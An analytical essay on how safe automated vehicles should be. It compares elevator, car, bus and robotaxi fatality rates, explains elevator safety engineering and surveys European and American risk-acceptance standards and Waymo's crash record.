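Whether elevators are safer than cars depends on whether deaths are counted per mile or per hour. Goodall gives 0.74 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles for elevators and 0.28 for cars, but 1.1 per 100 million passenger-hours for elevators and 7.9 for cars. The ranking reverses because elevators, by his figures, average only about 1.5 mph.

Both of his elevator rates depend on how many trips Americans take, a number he does not state. The usual figure is 18 billion a year. If each trip covers 45 feet in 20 seconds, as he assumes, that comes to:

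18 billion × 45 feet ÷ 5,280 ≈ 153 million passenger-miles

18 billion × 20 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 100 million passenger-hours

At Goodall's rates, 18 billion trips a year would produce about one death, but the actual number is about 12. Either rate would produce 11 deaths from 180 billion trips, so he evidently used a total of about 180 billion. If 18 billion is correct, his rates should be ten times higher.

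Both totals seem to come from the elevator industry. The 18 billion in the Los Angeles Times' *Elevator accident kills woman in Manhattan; such events are rare* (2011) is 900,000 elevators multiplied by an average of 20,000 passengers a year. The Washington department attributes a total of 20.6 billion to the manufacturers' trade association, and this is also 20,000 passengers for each of 1.03 million elevators. But the association's leaflet from the same year, National Elevator Industry (2020), gives 180 billion, and the only basis it gives is "typical travel patterns in North America".

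The larger total would mean that the average American rides an elevator about 540 times a year, although most Americans live in houses, and that the average elevator carries about 480 passengers a day. That seems too many, since the average includes elevators in churches, small clinics and two-story offices. The smaller total would mean only 55 passengers a day, which seems too few. American developers usually provide one elevator for every 50 to 100 apartments, and the residents of 75 apartments could easily make 250 trips a day.

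The association's mileage is consistent only with the larger total of 180 billion trips. Axios quotes it as 2.55 billion miles a year on elevators and escalators together. Escalators probably account for about 0.4 billion of those miles, assuming 105 billion rides of 20 feet each. If Americans covered the rest in 20.6 billion elevator trips, the average ride would be about 550 feet, or some fifty floors. But the mileage may have been calculated from the same assumptions as the 180 billion, so it does not confirm that total. The true number of trips is probably between the two totals.

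The elevator rates in the table are 12 passenger deaths a year divided by each total. The car and bus columns are Goodall's rates for occupants, and their first row assumes a ten-mile car trip and a five-mile bus trip.

| Deaths | Elevators, if 18 billion trips | Elevators, if 180 billion trips | Cars | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per billion trips | 0.67 | 0.07 | 28 | 0.75 |
| Per 100 million passenger-miles | 7.8 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.015 |
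| Per 100 million passenger-hours | 12 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 0.18 |

Elevators are deadlier than cars per mile, whichever total is right. They are safer than cars per hour only if the larger total is closer to the truth. They are at least 40 times safer than cars per trip, and at worst about as safe as buses. The trip is the sensible unit for elevators because people don't ride them to cover distance, and the usual alternative is the stairs.

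Uncertainty about the number of elevator trips can also reverse the ranking of elevators and escalators by injury rate. Escalators cause about 114 injuries per billion rides. Elevators cause about 680 per billion if Americans take 20.6 billion trips on them, and about 78 per billion if they take 180 billion.

Even the higher estimate of elevator deaths per trip would be almost useless as a target for a robotaxi company, because nobody could check whether the company had met it. A fleet providing 400,000 trips a week at that rate would average one passenger death about every seventy years.

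### What keeps the car under control

According to *The Evolution of Elevators*, frayed ropes and other mechanical failures caused so many accidents in early elevators that factory owners hesitated to use them even for cargo. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a platform in New York while an assistant cut its rope, and a spring device caught the platform before it could fall.

In a modern traction elevator, the usual type in tall buildings, steel ropes run from the car over a motor-driven grooved wheel to a counterweight. There are several ropes, and any one can normally hold the car. The Elevator Escalator Safety Foundation still includes the belief that a car hangs from a single rope in its safety brochure's list of myths.

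The safety gear, which descends from Otis's device, also works when the ropes are intact but the car is moving too fast. A separate loop of rope runs the height of the shaft and turns a wheel, the overspeed governor, in step with the car. If the car goes somewhat too fast, weights on the wheel swing outward and trip a switch that cuts the power and applies the brake. If the car keeps accelerating, the governor grips its own rope. The car is still descending, so the stationary rope pulls a lever on the car that forces wedges against the steel guide rails. This stops the car within a short distance, without electricity or a computer.

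The brake works on the same principle as the railway track circuit. Springs press it shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power failure stops the car.

Door interlocks prevent people from stepping into an empty shaft and elevators from leaving while someone is in the doorway. The door at each landing has a lock that normally opens only when the car is there, and an electrical contact that closes only when the door is locked. These contacts form a series circuit with those on the car door, the governor and other devices, and the motor cannot run or the brake release unless every contact is closed.

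The interlocks cannot help if the brake fails while the doors are open. The counterweight usually weighs as much as the car plus about half its maximum load, so a nearly empty car tends to rise. Suppose that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms and has a capacity of 1,000, and that its counterweight weighs 2,000. With one 75-kilogram passenger aboard, the counterweight is 425 kilograms heavier. If the brake lets go, and friction and the weight of the machinery are ignored:

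Acceleration = 425 × 9.8 / (1,575 + 2,000) ≈ 1.2 meters per second squared

The car would rise 1.2 meters in about 1.4 seconds, which is too fast for a person in the doorway to react.

In June 2006, an elevator in a Tokyo apartment building rose with its doors open and killed a sixteen-year-old boy who was getting out. Japan has since required new elevators to have a second means of stopping such movement. The North American code already had a similar rule. Its 2000 edition called for equipment that detects unintended movement with the doors open and a brake that stops the car immediately, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Why you don't have to think twice about boarding an elevator*. Europe adopted a similar rule about a decade later. These rules mainly cover new elevators, and an elevator can stay in use for decades.

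Hydraulic elevators, which suit low buildings, push the car up with a piston. They make up 73% of the elevators regulated by Washington's department, which does not cover Seattle or Spokane. Many of them have no ropes, governor or safety gear. Their typical fault is a leak, which normally lets the car sink slowly, though a ruptured cylinder can drop it much faster.

Most American states and cities base their rules on a national code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, but they adopt new editions at their own pace. Until 2018, Washington was two editions behind. Its inspectors visit working elevators every year, and the department can take a machine out of service by "red-tagging" it. About 660 of its elevators and other lifting machines were red-tagged in the 2021 analysis, though some at the owner's request.

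The code also requires a more demanding test every five years, in which technicians check the brakes and safety gear with a full load. The national code now allows methods that don't use the load. Washington's department decided to forbid them because it believed they had not been shown to be as safe. It also ordered owners of older elevators to install a stop switch that mechanics can reach before they climb onto the car, at about $500 each. It estimated that between 1,600 and 2,400 elevators lacked one.

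### How people get hurt

A falling elevator car is among the rarest elevator accidents, though it is the one people fear most. Only two of the 91 deaths on Miller & Hine's page came from an elevator collapse. More than half of the victims died in falls. About half of these people fell on the same level, especially as they left the car, and the rest fell down the shaft. Sixteen of the dead were ten or younger.

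An elevator car that stops an inch or two above the floor can trip an old person, and the fall can be fatal. Governors and interlocks don't prevent this mild mechanical fault. Falls into the shaft more often result from a failure of the protection itself. McCann and Zaleski found that 18 of the 68 passengers who died while riding elevators at work from 1992 to 2003 fell after a door opened with no car behind it.

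Passengers in a stalled car can also fall into the shaft if they force the doors, climb down to the landing below and slip backward through the gap beneath the car. Since 1980, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, manufacturers have fitted restrictors that keep the doors locked when the car is more than 18 inches from a floor.

Maintenance sometimes creates the danger. In December 2011 an elevator in a Manhattan office building shot upward as a woman was stepping in, and crushed her. City investigators found that mechanics had bypassed the door circuit and let passengers back in without restoring it. The interlocks were sound, but nothing prevented the mechanics from disabling them.

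Most worker deaths happen in the shaft. Of the 173 people who died working on or near elevators in McCann and Zaleski's study, 84 fell, 36 were caught in moving machinery, and 26 were struck by something, usually a descending elevator. At least ten of the dead were untrained workers trying to fix a jammed elevator, and others had gone into the shaft to fetch keys. The standard precaution is to switch off the power and lock the switch, with the worker keeping the key.

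It is harder to establish how often the equipment is at fault. The Washington department attributes most accidents to reckless behavior by passengers or maintenance workers. Yet its investigators blamed the equipment for 38% of the elevator accidents they examined from 2011 to 2019, compared with 2% of the escalator accidents. They examined only about 20 elevator accidents a year. At the national rate, hospitals in the same area would have treated about 256 elevator injuries a year, so the department probably sees a small and unusual selection of cases.

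### The end of the elevator operator

Early elevator operators controlled the car's speed with a lever, judged by eye when to stop level with the floor, and worked the doors by hand. Manufacturers automated these tasks one at a time over about thirty-five years. Machinery that brought the car level with the floor appeared around 1915. In the 1920s manufacturers introduced a system in which the operator pressed buttons for the floors passengers requested and the car stopped at them automatically. By the 1940s an operator in a modern tower mostly worked the doors, answered questions and kept the crowd moving.

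The last problem was the morning rush. In large buildings, a lobby employee told each operator when to leave so that the cars did not all travel together. Without operators, an automatic controller had to choose which car answered each call and when to send a car away half full. In 1950 Otis installed such a controller in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, usually considered the first large office building to run its elevators without operators. This fits the twenty-five-year gap that Miller found.

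The New York strike came five years before the Dallas installation. On September 24, 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen and other building workers walked out, and they stayed out for most of a week, until Governor Thomas Dewey persuaded both sides to accept arbitration. Landlords who wanted automatic elevators could not yet buy a proven system for a busy tower, so the strike alone cannot explain the timing of automation.

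Operators then disappeared almost completely. The economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that only one, elevator operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation.

The recorded voices, telephones and advertisements that Henn described helped owners win over tenants who were used to having an operator. Some also had practical value, such as the telephone, which a passenger in a stalled car could use to call for help. The red stop button's value was more doubtful because it let a nervous rider halt the car but also let a prankster or a robber hold it between floors. Engineers preferred to do without the button, though it probably did the most to give riders a sense of control, and later American codes put it behind a key on new passenger elevators.

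### The argument from elevators to cars

Henn's story and Waymo's list of precedents both suggest that people will come to accept driverless cars as they accepted driverless elevators. This is probably right, since robotaxis have found riders much sooner than driverless elevators did, but public acceptance is not evidence that the cars are safe.

A stronger version of the argument holds that people were wrong to fear driverless elevators and are making the same mistake about driverless cars. This depends on whether cars also have the features that made elevators safe without an operator, four of which matter most.

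An elevator moves along a fixed path. Its controller must track the car's position and speed, and it can respond to any hazard by stopping. An automated driving system must also steer, and a swerve that avoids one person may endanger another.

The shaft has no other traffic, and the people who do enter it die in elevator accidents at a much higher rate than passengers. Dong and colleagues calculated that elevator installers and repairers died in elevator-related accidents at a rate of 14.9 per 100,000 full-time workers a year, while the 12 passenger deaths a year work out to about 0.004 per 100,000 Americans. The two rates measure exposure differently, and mechanics spend their whole working day around elevators, but that alone can't explain a gap of several thousandfold. An ordinary elevator has sensors that detect people in its doorway but usually none that detect a mechanic in the shaft,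 so its safety depends on almost nobody being there. A robotaxi always has people around it, so it has to detect them.

An elevator's safety logic is simple enough to check in full. Suppose an elevator in a ten-story building has 15 safety switches wired in series, each either open or closed. Of the 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations, only the one with every switch closed lets the car move. Because the switches are in series, a technician can open each one in turn and confirm that the elevator will not run, without trying every combination. The program that decides which car answers which call may be very complicated, but a mistake in it will normally only make people wait longer. In an automated driving system, preventing collisions depends on the complicated software that interprets the sensors.

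Finally, an elevator can nearly always stop safely, because a stopped car with its doors closed rarely endangers anyone. Fire is the main exception. By one estimate, passengers get stuck on roughly one elevator ride in 100,000. If robotaxis stopped unexpectedly at the same rate, a fleet making 400,000 trips a week would leave about four vehicles a week standing in the road. A city could cope with that if the stops were scattered, but less easily if many happened at once, as in San Francisco's power failure, because stopped robotaxis, unlike stopped elevators, block the streets.

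The analogy also leaves out people who never chose to take the risk. Riders who walked out of the first driverless elevators could avoid nearly all of the danger by taking the stairs, but a cyclist who distrusts robotaxis still has to share the road with them. The cyclist is also not a customer, unlike the people targeted by the advertisements that showed grandmothers pressing elevator buttons.

Two features of the elevator system could nevertheless be useful for cars. Regulators inspect individual elevators and can take any of them out of service, whereas American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The governor and safety gear also work independently of the controller, so a fault in the controller does not disable them. A robotaxi could have a separate emergency brake with its own sensors and simpler software, and some developers already build in such backups. This brake would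 be harder to design than a governor because it has to recognize obstacles, while a governor only has to measure speed. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the car behind may run into the robotaxi.

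## Accepted risk as a standard: surveys and rules

Goodall presents the safety records of buses and trains as "examples of accepted risks". The underlying argument has two premises: that the public accepts the danger of buses, trains and elevators, and that a danger people accept in one service is acceptable in a comparable one. If both are true, an automated vehicle that is as safe as a bus is safe enough.

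People's acceptance of the risk of riding a bus does not show that they would find a more dangerous vehicle unacceptable. They also accept private cars, whose occupants die at many times the rate of bus passengers, so the same reasoning would allow a robotaxi as dangerous as an ordinary car. Anyone who wants to require robotaxis to be as safe as buses also has to argue that a company owes more protection to passengers who hand over control than motorists owe to themselves.

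### Whether riding shows consent

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from what people do. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in those imposed on them.

Using the risks people already take as a safety standard works only if people know those risks and could avoid them. Few bus riders know the death rate per mile, and many have no car. Someone who works on the thirtieth floor has little choice but to take the elevator. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people about thirty activities and technologies. The respondents generally considered the existing risks too high, so people evidently tolerate risks they want reduced.

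People's willingness to ride buses also doesn't show that those outside the bus, who make up most of those killed, accept the risk. Any acceptance on their behalf is political. Voters and officials know that buses sometimes kill pedestrians, and they keep the buses running. Political acceptance can change after a single accident, as it did for elevators in Japan after the 2006 death in Tokyo.

### Machines, control and disasters

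Even if the public accepts the risk of buses, it may not accept the same risk from a robotaxi, because people may judge machines more harshly than human drivers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while no state has suspended human driving over a comparable crash. But the injury was not the state's only concern, since it also accused Cruise of withholding video of the crash. JRC, the European Commission's research center, says manufacturers may allow for people's particular reluctance to accept crashes involving automated vehicles, and that tightening their criteria over time may be good practice.

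Passengers control neither robotaxis nor buses, which is a reason to prefer the bus benchmark to the car benchmark, at least for passengers.

Accidents that kill many people at once are a harder case. The train collision at Tempi killed 57 people, and Greece's transport minister resigned the next day. About as many people die on European Union roads every day without any such reaction. It is hard to defend giving a death less weight because the person died alone, but a disaster can also reveal a fault that will kill again. A fault in the software shared by a robotaxi fleet would be of this kind, which is a reason to judge the fleet's rare failures more like a railway's than like those of individual drivers.

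### What people say they would accept

Surveys ask people what risk they would accept, which avoids the problem of inferring consent from use. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Each respondent judged only human-driven or only self-driving vehicles, so nobody could deliberately set a stricter standard for the machine. The risks varied in size and were expressed as deaths per kilometer or per head of population. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), respondents chose among four answers, from "never accept" to "fully accept". Liu, Yang and Xu then fitted curves relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its size, and used them to compare the two kinds of vehicle at the same level of acceptance.

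By Goodall's account, half of the respondents accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers but only 0.028 for automated vehicles, or 86% fewer. Liu and colleagues concluded from their curves that self-driving vehicles would be "tolerable" if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and "broadly acceptable" at about a hundredth of the current risk, the level that half of the respondents hoped for. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* converts the tolerable level into three to five deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 17.4 worldwide from ordinary traffic.

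The exact figures are doubtful because respondents read that American traffic kills 1.7 people per billion vehicle-kilometers, about a quarter of the true rate. Half of them wanted automated vehicles to be 90% safer than the rate they saw, which is 98% safer than the true rate. Nobody knows whether better-informed respondents would have asked for the same 90% reduction or the same absolute risk.

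Goodall's paper also wrongly equates 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles with 3.2 per billion kilometers, which is 0.51 per 100 million miles. If the kilometer figures are the originals, half of the respondents accepted 0.07 deaths per 100 million miles for automated vehicles, 94% below the American average. The ratio between the rates accepted for automated vehicles and for human drivers is the same either way, because the error changes both by the same factor.

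Goodall applied the survey standards to American car rates, and the results can be compared with bus rates. A bus easily meets the tolerable level for its own occupants, with 0.015 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles against a limit of 0.057. It falls far short for people outside. Buses kill 1.6 of them per 100 million vehicle-miles, while a vehicle 80% safer than a car would kill about 0.16. The public therefore lives with buses that kill people outside them at ten times the rate that Tianjin's respondents would tolerate from a self-driving car. Either people demand more safety in surveys than they insist on in practice, or they are less willing to accept the risk from buses than their use of them suggests.

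Nees, whose survey Goodall also reviews, suspected that people cannot judge very small numbers, so he asked for rankings instead. His 504 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, first ranked their own driving. 81% placed themselves above the median driver, and the typical participant claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers. They then ranked how safe an automated vehicle should be before it is allowed on public streets. The typical participant placed it 8.7 percentile points above themselves, and 66% wanted it to be safer than they were. Most chose a rank between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

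These answers are hard to convert into a crash rate. The naturalistic study that Goodall used recorded 1,148 crashes among 3,546 drivers, so at least two-thirds of the drivers had none. Everyone from about the 33rd percentile to the 99th had the same crash-free record, and a vehicle held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash. Drivers may also misjudge their own rank. If a driver at the 40th percentile believes they are at the 70th and wants a vehicle at the 90th, it is unclear whether they want a vehicle that matches the safest drivers or only one somewhat safer than themselves.

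Public polls usually measure trust rather than acceptable risk. In the American Automobile Association's poll of early 2025, 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. A person can be afraid of flying and still think airlines are safe enough to operate, so these answers do not help set a numerical limit on risk. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the Tianjin researchers called their results "not conclusive" and wanted to repeat the survey in more countries.

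*Acceptable Risk of Self-Driving Vehicles* cites the policy researchers Kalra and Groves, who favor a less stringent safety policy. They reason that a vehicle slightly safer than the average driver already saves lives, so waiting for a much safer one would mean more deaths in the meantime. This argument holds only if the vehicles replace human driving.

### The French principle of equivalence

French law uses existing services as a standard, whether or not anyone has consented to their risks. A 2003 decree on metros, trams and other guided transport requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as what already exists. Engineers call this principle GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, quotes the 2003 decree and explains that a decree of June 2021 extended the principle to automated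 road transport (STRMTG, 2022).

The current wording covers passengers, operating staff and third parties. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) describes the aim as preventing safety from getting worse. That aim is easier to defend than the argument from accepted risk, because a city may be unhappy with the safety of its buses and still reasonably refuse to replace them with something more dangerous.

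The word "globally" allows an operator to make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, such as a technical limitation with stricter maintenance. But operators may not count lives saved when passengers switch from cars. A robotaxi service that was more dangerous than a bus but safer than the cars it replaced could therefore fail the standard, even if it reduced deaths in the city. Without this rule, an operator could justify a dangerous vehicle with an optimistic forecast of how many motorists would use it.

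An operator can show equivalence in three ways. It should follow a regulation or technical standard if one applies. If none does, it can compare the new system with a similar one that has run for at least two years with a good record, normally in France or elsewhere in the European Union. Otherwise it must analyze every hazard. The guide generally requires a comparison system of the same type, so the developer of an automated shuttle cannot simply cite the safety of a driverless metro. It can use particular metro components, such as fire alarms, if an approved assessor agrees that they suit the shuttle.

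The operator uses accident data when analyzing hazards. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) gives the following reference rates for fatal accidents from 2015 to 2019. It then multiplies each rate by 0.2 to reflect a competent and careful driver and the EU's goal of reducing road deaths.

| Kind of travel | Fatal accidents per 100 million km | After the 0.2 correction |
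|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| National roads | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Other roads | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Urban public transport | 2.84 | 0.57 |

The bus reference is the most lenient of the four. Even after the correction, it would allow an automated bus to have fatal accidents almost as often per kilometer as existing traffic on ordinary roads, 0.57 against 0.63. The bus rate is high partly because of where city buses run and partly because of how accidents are counted. In the road figures, a collision between two cars is counted once and divided by the mileage of all traffic, while the bus figures include every accident that involves a bus. The French transport ministry nevertheless chose city buses as a "particularly safe" reference in DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), although by its own figures their fatal accident rate outside the Paris region was seven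 times that of national roads.

The operator next subtracts accidents that even a careful driver could not avoid, such as being hit from behind at a red light, along with those caused by mechanical failures, which other rules cover. It divides what remains among the hazards. For each hazard, the rate at which the system creates the dangerous situation, multiplied by the chance that the situation ends in an accident, gives the accident rate, and the sum of these must stay below the target:

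Σ (rate of dangerous situation × chance that it leads to an accident) ≤ target

Suppose an operator allots a tenth of the 0.57 to running red lights, and one such violation in twenty causes a death. The vehicle may then run a red light no more than about once in 88 million kilometers. Engineers can design and test for a requirement like this more easily than for a death rate.

Although the guides are not binding, following them creates a presumption of compliance.

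### The German mortality rule

German railway engineers have another rule, which needs no existing service for comparison. They call it MEM, for minimum endogenous mortality, and it starts from the lowest death rate from natural causes at any age. In developed countries that is the rate for children between about 5 and 15, which the European railway standard EN 50126 puts at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in 5,000. A new technical system should not noticeably add to it. The standard allows each system a twentieth of the rate, on the assumption that a person is exposed to many systems at once:

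2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

For someone who rides in a robotaxi for an hour a day, the limit works out to about 2.7 deaths per 100 million passenger-hours. That is a third of Goodall's rate for car occupants but 15 times his rate for bus occupants, so the rule is much more lenient than a bus benchmark. Current traffic as a whole kills 11.5 Americans per 100,000 a year, more than eleven times the limit.

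The rule protects bystanders as well as passengers, and it does not depend on what risks people have accepted. But it limits each person's risk, not the total number of deaths. A robotaxi service in a city of 800,000 could kill eight people a year and still comply if everyone there were exposed to the full limit. Out of concern about disasters, the standard sets a tighter limit for systems that could kill a hundred or more people at once, but this would hardly affect a passenger car. The choice of a twentieth is a convention, and children's mortality has fallen since engineers adopted the figure.

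### The European figure of 10⁻⁷

Annex II of EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires these vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users "when compared with comparable transport services and situations". The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the technology.

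A footnote in Annex II of the EU regulation on automated vehicles suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing them to market, "based on current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars". The figure therefore reflects road vehicles in general, not buses alone. It is not binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation, mainly to permit automated parking systems in unlimited numbers, but left Annex II unchanged.

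The European figure of one death in ten million hours equals 10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-hours. Goodall found that American buses of all kinds killed 17.8 people outside the bus per 100 million vehicle-hours. If about 20 people are aboard, his occupant rate adds 3.6 deaths, for a total of about 21. The European figure is therefore about half the death rate of American buses.

The difference is greater for city buses. DGITM declined to publish hourly rates because they would require strong assumptions about speed, and the speeds below are rough assumptions. The American figure comes from the Federal Transit Administration and includes suicides.

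| Deaths of all kinds | Per 100 million vehicle-km | Assumed speed | Per 100 million vehicle-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| French motorways, 2012–2018 | 0.115 | 110 km/h | 13 |
| French national roads, 2012–2018 | 0.571 | 70 km/h | 40 |
| French city buses, 2012–2019 | 2.92 | 18 km/h | 53 |
| American city buses, fiscal 2025 | 2.39 | 18 km/h | 43 |
| EU indicative figure | – | – | 10 |

City buses in both countries have four to five times as many deaths per hour as the European figure allows. Errors in the assumed speed cannot explain the gap, because French buses would have to average 3.4 km/h, slower than walking pace, to meet the European figure. That figure is close to the death rate on French motorways. An automated bus that exactly matched today's city buses would satisfy the accepted-risk argument but far exceed the European figure.

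A single hourly figure also allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometer. At 130 km/h it allows 0.08 deaths per 100 million kilometers, and at 5 km/h, the speed of a car parking itself, it allows 2. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft regulation on these grounds, arguing that the criteria should use recent data for the particular area and service, since decades-old national figures for whole categories of vehicle could make parking less safe. According to JRC, the 10⁻⁷ figure also leaves out the performance of careful drivers, which manufacturers should consider under the regulation. It is therefore better understood as a starting point than as a measure of what the regulation requires.

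### Standards based on a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which does not refer to buses or trains, requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. British courts already apply the standard of a competent and careful driver when deciding whether someone has driven carelessly or dangerously. The second aim is broader than the French principle because it covers the effect on all road users, so it could count both the motorists who switch to automated vehicles and the extra traffic the vehicles create.

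A careful-driver standard compares two drivers in the same vehicle on the same street, so it avoids the main defect of the bus benchmark, which is that the weight of a bus distorts the result. But it is hard to express as a rate, because nobody keeps accident statistics for careful drivers. Goodall estimated a rate for model driving 33% below the average. The French correction implies 80%, though it includes a political goal and applies to fatal accidents, in which drink and speed probably matter more.

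UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, bases its standard on a careful driver's reactions instead of an accident rate. It requires these systems to avoid every collision that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. For a vehicle cutting in ahead, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds. From 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 meters to stop and would hit a stationary obstacle that appeared 30 meters ahead, so a system that also hit it would not fail this test. A regulator can check such cases one by one on a track or in simulation.

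The model is less useful in cities, where a careful driver's main skill is anticipation, such as slowing down before a ball rolls into the road. A reaction time does not capture that skill. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft keeps the competent and careful driver as its reference but depends more on manufacturers' safety arguments and audits.

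### What developers use to decide

RAND's *Safe Enough*, which Uber's self-driving unit requested in 2019, distinguishes between safety as a measurement, as a process and as a threshold. The accepted-risk argument provides a threshold, but American developers have relied mainly on process.

In 2020 Waymo released its software for a particular area, use and type of vehicle when its executives judged that the release would create no "unreasonable risks to safety". They considered how well the system avoided crashes, completed trips without a driver and obeyed traffic rules, along with engineering judgment. The company did not publish a death or injury rate that the software had to meet. In 2025 Waymo researchers proposed more detailed release criteria, including the predicted risk of collision and how often the vehicle holds up traffic. Similarly, under UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating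 autonomous vehicles, developers write a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard does not prescribe how to design the vehicle.

Some developers have borrowed a threshold from another kind of transport. Engineers at Ford, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted to know how reliably a car must track its own position. They set out to make road travel a hundred times safer, which would match the rate of commercial aviation, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per vehicle-mile. After allowing for crashes that kill more than one person, they set a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assumed that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, and divided the permitted failures equally between the automated driver and the rest of the vehicle:

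2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻² × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)

At an average of 15 mph, the target is about 0.3 fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle-hours, roughly thirty times stricter than the European figure. The case for it is weak, because the engineers attribute 94% of crashes to human error and 2% each to vehicle faults, the environment and unknown causes. If the automated driver fails only as often as vehicle parts do now, 8% of today's crashes would remain, about a twelvefold improvement rather than a hundredfold one. The target is more useful for deciding how reliable a component should be than for predicting how safe the whole vehicle will be.

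Developers choose their own criteria in both Europe and the United States, and the main difference is who checks them. In the EU, the manufacturer must defend its criteria to an approval authority before selling the vehicle, and in France an approved independent body also assesses each automated transport service on its route. In the United States, a company can decide that a risk is reasonable without first persuading a federal regulator.

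## Robotaxis measured against buses and trains

American developers have mostly avoided promising a crash rate in advance, but Waymo has now driven far enough for outsiders to calculate the rate it achieved. Waymo publishes its mileage and its American competitors publish little or none, so for now the American robotaxi record is Waymo's. The company reports crashes per vehicle-mile and compares them with those of human drivers. Comparing Waymo with buses and trains requires converting to passenger-miles, which removes part of its advantage.

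### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly 90% of them around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million through March, so the total grew by about 50 million miles in one quarter.

| Crashes per million vehicle-miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
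| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Based on the percentages, Waymo's vehicles had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's vehicles had three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

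Waymo's crash total includes every crash in which one of its vehicles takes part, so the comparable figure for human drivers is their rate of crash involvements. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crash involvements per million miles. Using the lower figure makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

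Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes that depend on the driver's judgment. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 for the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. Its advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. These make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the robotaxi from behind. Software can do little to prevent that, so further improvements in Waymo's driving may lower its injury rate more slowly than the gains so far suggest.

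Waymo's vehicles are also newer than the average car, and new cars crash less no matter who drives them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined the effect of vehicle age using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

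### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used a different method to reach the figure of 68% fewer crashes. Robotaxi companies had to report every contact to the federal government, including scrapes that motorists would not report. The researchers adjusted for this by reducing the robotaxi count rather than raising the human rate. They read the written account of each crash and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

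The study started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. It then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not crashes, such as running over small debris. Of the remaining 736, it classified 159 as certainly or possibly worth reporting, and 64 of these involved Waymo vehicles with no driver. Across 50 million miles, those 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Given the number of crashes, the true reduction in the crash rate is probably between 60% and 75%.

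The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment about which incidents to count. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 372 incidents in the sample, and counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The researchers were certain about only 25, which alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human one. To be cautious, they also included 39 doubtful cases.

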